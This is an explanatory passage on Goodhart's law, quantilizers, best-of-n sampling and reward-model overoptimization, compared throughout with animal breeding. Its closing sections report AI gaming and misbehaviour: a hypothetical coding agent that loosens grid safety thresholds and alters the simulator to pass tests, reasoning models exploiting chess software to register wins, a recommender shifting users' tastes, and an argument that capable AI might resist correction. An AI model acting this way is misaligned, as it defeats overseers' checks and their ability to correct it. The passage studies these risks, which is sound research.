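Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a misleading score. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a jumping robot should travel forward without falling, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the misleading score was the game's own, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

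For each game, Carey ranked hundreds or thousands of human attempts by the misleading score and trained neural networks, called quantilizers, to imitate the best 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. For comparison, a maximizer learned by trial and error to raise the score, and it scored well but earned little true reward. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill, its robot leaned forward and fell, and its pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three games.

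The quantilizers did less well against a network that imitated all the human attempts. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but the milder ones barely improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Theory predicted a different pattern, because pinball is the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applies. One possible reason is that the networks only approximated true quantilizers. The best 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

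### The best of n answers

More recent experiments use language models. Developers train a *reward model*, usually on human comparisons of answers, to predict which answers people will prefer. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this method needs no extra training but can make results worse if the reward model is flawed.

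Best-of-n resembles keeping the top 1/n. An answer is chosen only if the other n − 1 answers score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹ if a fraction u of all possible answers score lower than it does. Its chance of being the system's final answer is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times its chance in a single draw. With n = 10, an answer at the very top becomes ten times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median about a fiftieth as likely. No answer can become more than n times as likely, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

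Under that cap, best-of-n has a slightly lower average score than sampling from the top 1/n, because it sometimes returns an answer from below that range. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten answers averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.76 for the top tenth. For the best of 100 and the top hundredth, the figures are 2.51 and 2.67. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the average score of the best answer grows roughly as √(2 log n), so large increases in n add little, as does very strict selection in breeding.

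Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, paired 13 reward models with five kinds of task that have checkable answers, and chose from up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. Selection backfired in the other six, all in programming. The table includes four of these six, and results from a separate mathematics experiment with up to 256 answers.

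| Reward model and task | Best n | Loss of correctness at the largest n tested |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B, programming | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B, programming | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B, programming | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B, programming | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Tulu-3 8B, mathematics, answer only | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu-3 8B, mathematics, question and answer | 64 | 0.5 points (could be chance) |
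| Skywork Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 256 | None |

If the best n is 1, picking an answer at random works best. Limiting n then reduces the harm, but any selection is still a mistake, and the remedy is a better reward model. Of the 65 combinations, only Eurus showed a clear rise followed by a clear fall. For the six bad combinations, Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on n, which raised correctness on the other half by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

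The Tulu result also suggests that small changes in a reward model's input can matter. The model failed when given only the answers, but not when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. The unusual input format may have contributed.

A better reward model can withstand more selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. The highest true reward each small model could achieve rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If this peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

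Their theory sets two ceilings on the true gain, in standard deviations of true reward:

√(2K) and √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

K measures how far the system departs from its original behavior, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1. Once K exceeds log(pM), further selection relies on distinctions that the data can't support, so n should grow roughly in proportion to M. In breeding, more accurate records speed up the gain and the side effect equally, whereas more comparisons here correct errors in the score itself.

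All these experiments are closer to equal-time than to equal-gain comparisons, because a smaller n also produces a lower reward-model score. When a smaller n gives better answers, it does so because it stops at a lower score, not because it reaches the higher score more safely.

### When more pressure turns harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy score as the sum of the true goal and an error. They keep the top fraction α of candidates by score, as in truncation selection, and calculate how the average value of the goal among those kept changes as α shrinks. If the error is independent of the goal and the goal has an upper limit, the result follows one of three patterns, depending on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues derive the same three patterns.

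| Distribution of errors | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Keeps rising toward its maximum |
| Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |

A candidate can get a very high score because it does well on the goal or because its score contains a large error. If errors follow a bell curve, each additional unit of error is much less likely than the one before. A candidate that does well on the goal then has a large advantage, because it needs less error to reach the cut-off. If errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so doing well on the goal makes little difference, and the top scorers are hardly better than random candidates.

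El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for scores whose errors follow a power law: keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious when extreme values of the goal are also common. In one such calculation, harm began only when the fraction kept was about one in four million.

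Breeding usually resembles the bell-curve case, because most target traits are the sum of many small influences. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error be correlated. If the two together follow a bell curve and the cut-off m is high, the average goal among selected candidates is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With c = 0, the fraction is a/(a + b), which has the same form as heritability. The goal then rises in proportion to the cut-off without ever turning down. If a + c were negative, which Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, the goal would fall from the start, like leg health in the invented flock. Neither case has a peak at which a milder rule could stop.

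Bell-curve scores can produce a peak if the scores of bad candidates vary more than those of good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct, correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

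| Cut-off score | Share of answers kept | Share of kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

In this case, a quantilizer that keeps the top half of answers does far better than one that keeps the top hundredth, even though correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones. The closest parallel in breeding is a rare harmful variant with a large effect on the target trait. This is one of the few cases where milder selection reduced the harm even when the gain in the target trait was the same.

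*Take Goodhart Seriously* builds on this theory to argue for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure how common extreme errors are or locate the turning point in advance. The paper proposes stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. It describes the harmful pattern as a plausible default.

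Gui and colleagues' results are more reassuring, at least for tasks with checkable answers. Most combinations showed no harm, and a sample of checked answers helped predict which ones would be harmful. But a safe result at n = 32 doesn't guarantee safety at larger n. If the reward model is wrong only about the top millionth of answers, its errors will have a negligible effect until n approaches a million.

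Stopping optimization early also gives up some reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran about 30,000 simulations in small artificial environments with varying proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, so most did not need early stopping to prevent a fall. A stopping rule based on the largest possible mismatch between the proxy and true rewards prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

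### What a correlation can guarantee

A genetic correlation predicts the average side effect of selection. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove what a correlation between proxy and true reward can guarantee. They measure the correlation, r, over the behavior of a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. With both rewards in standard deviations of that behavior,

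true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The term χ² measures how far the new behavior departs from the base policy. It is one less than the average ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the base policy, where the average is taken over the new system's actions.

The bound comes from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behavior of size χ² can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

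A quantilizer makes each option in its top group 1/q times as likely, so χ² is 1/q − 1. The table applies the theorem to a normally distributed proxy with r = 0.9. The last column gives the expected gain if the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal.

| Fraction q | Proxy gain (i) | Guaranteed true gain | Expected true gain (r × i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
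| 10% | 1.76 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

The guarantee is highest at 25%, but the expected gain keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. A breeder can usually rely on the last column for a few generations. An AI developer who knows nothing about the extremes can rely only on the guarantee, which is above zero only if the correlation exceeds about 0.6.

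Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea by training systems with a penalty for departing from the base policy. Higher true reward is better in every row, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | Penalty on departure (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
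| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the unlimited system raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway moved freely. The limited systems did better than both the base policy and unlimited optimization. But these results use the best version and strength of the penalty for each task, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

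The penalty's effect also depended on what it applied to. In the insulin task, a system could stay close to the base policy in each dose, giving slightly less insulin to save money, and still let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the overall pattern of glucose levels and doses improved on the base policy, but penalizing changes in individual doses did not. In breeding, a limit on selection within each generation has the same weakness as a limit on each dose.

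### A theorem for limited capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that suitably limited optimization can do better than either no optimization or full optimization. In their model, an ignorant system is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and does no further harm. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal, however, could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

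They first show that full optimization is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. Most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the system needs fallbacks, and the information required is roughly the amount needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of fallbacks. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, although a second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value.

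The limited system in their second theorem chooses its behavior to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from uninformed behavior)

where λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the system copies the uninformed behavior, and as λ grows it becomes a maximizer. The theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, states that even if the designer can convey very little information, some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than uninformed behavior does. It requires only that some of the equally promising uninformed choices may turn out better than others.

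The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't show how to find them. It also limits the total departure from a fixed starting point, so the closest equivalent in breeding is deciding to stop selection at a certain weight, not limiting the proportion selected in each generation.

### Where the comparison with breeding fails

Much of the benefit of mild selection in the animal experiments came from keeping more parents, which reduced inbreeding. AI systems don't mate, and a developer can copy one model any number of times without weakening it. The flour beetle results, the best evidence for milder selection in animals, are therefore weak evidence for milder optimization of AI. The harms from correlated traits, variants with large effects and traits pushed too far don't depend on inbreeding, so the results on those harms are more relevant to AI.

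Developers can also correct mistakes more easily than breeders can. They can save a model before training and restore it exactly, whereas a selected flock may have lost gene variants for good. They can also test many levels of pressure from the same starting point, as Gui and colleagues did by reusing one set of answers for every value of n. A breeder would need a separate line for each level.

This advantage shrinks if developers repeatedly train a model on its own highest-scoring answers. Each round starts from the previous round's results, as in breeding, so the cap on harm multiplies with each round. Five rounds of best-of-4 could make an answer up to 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start.

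Other differences make AI more dangerous. Animals have to survive and reproduce, which limits some harms. The low-weight chickens in Virginia stopped getting smaller partly because the lightest hens could not lay. A program that earns a high score in a harmful way may still run perfectly well, so it has no such limit. Breeding also moves in small steps from living animals, while an AI system may find a strategy that people have never tried, such as blocking every on-ramp. Best-of-n avoids part of this problem because it chooses only among answers the original model could have produced, but further training isn't restricted this way.

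An AI system, unlike a hen being weighed, can also change the measurement. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites a real case in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

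AI systems can also change the people whose reactions they depend on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shifted a user's tastes. The designer's measure underestimated this effect but still correlated at 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score among the candidates was 56,539.

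Breeders could change course, as US dairy breeders did over fertility, because their animals could not prevent it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a sufficiently capable AI system might resist correction, since a system that stays in operation can score higher than one that people shut down. Developers would then have lost the control they needed to restore an earlier model, and restoring it would not undo anything the later model had done.
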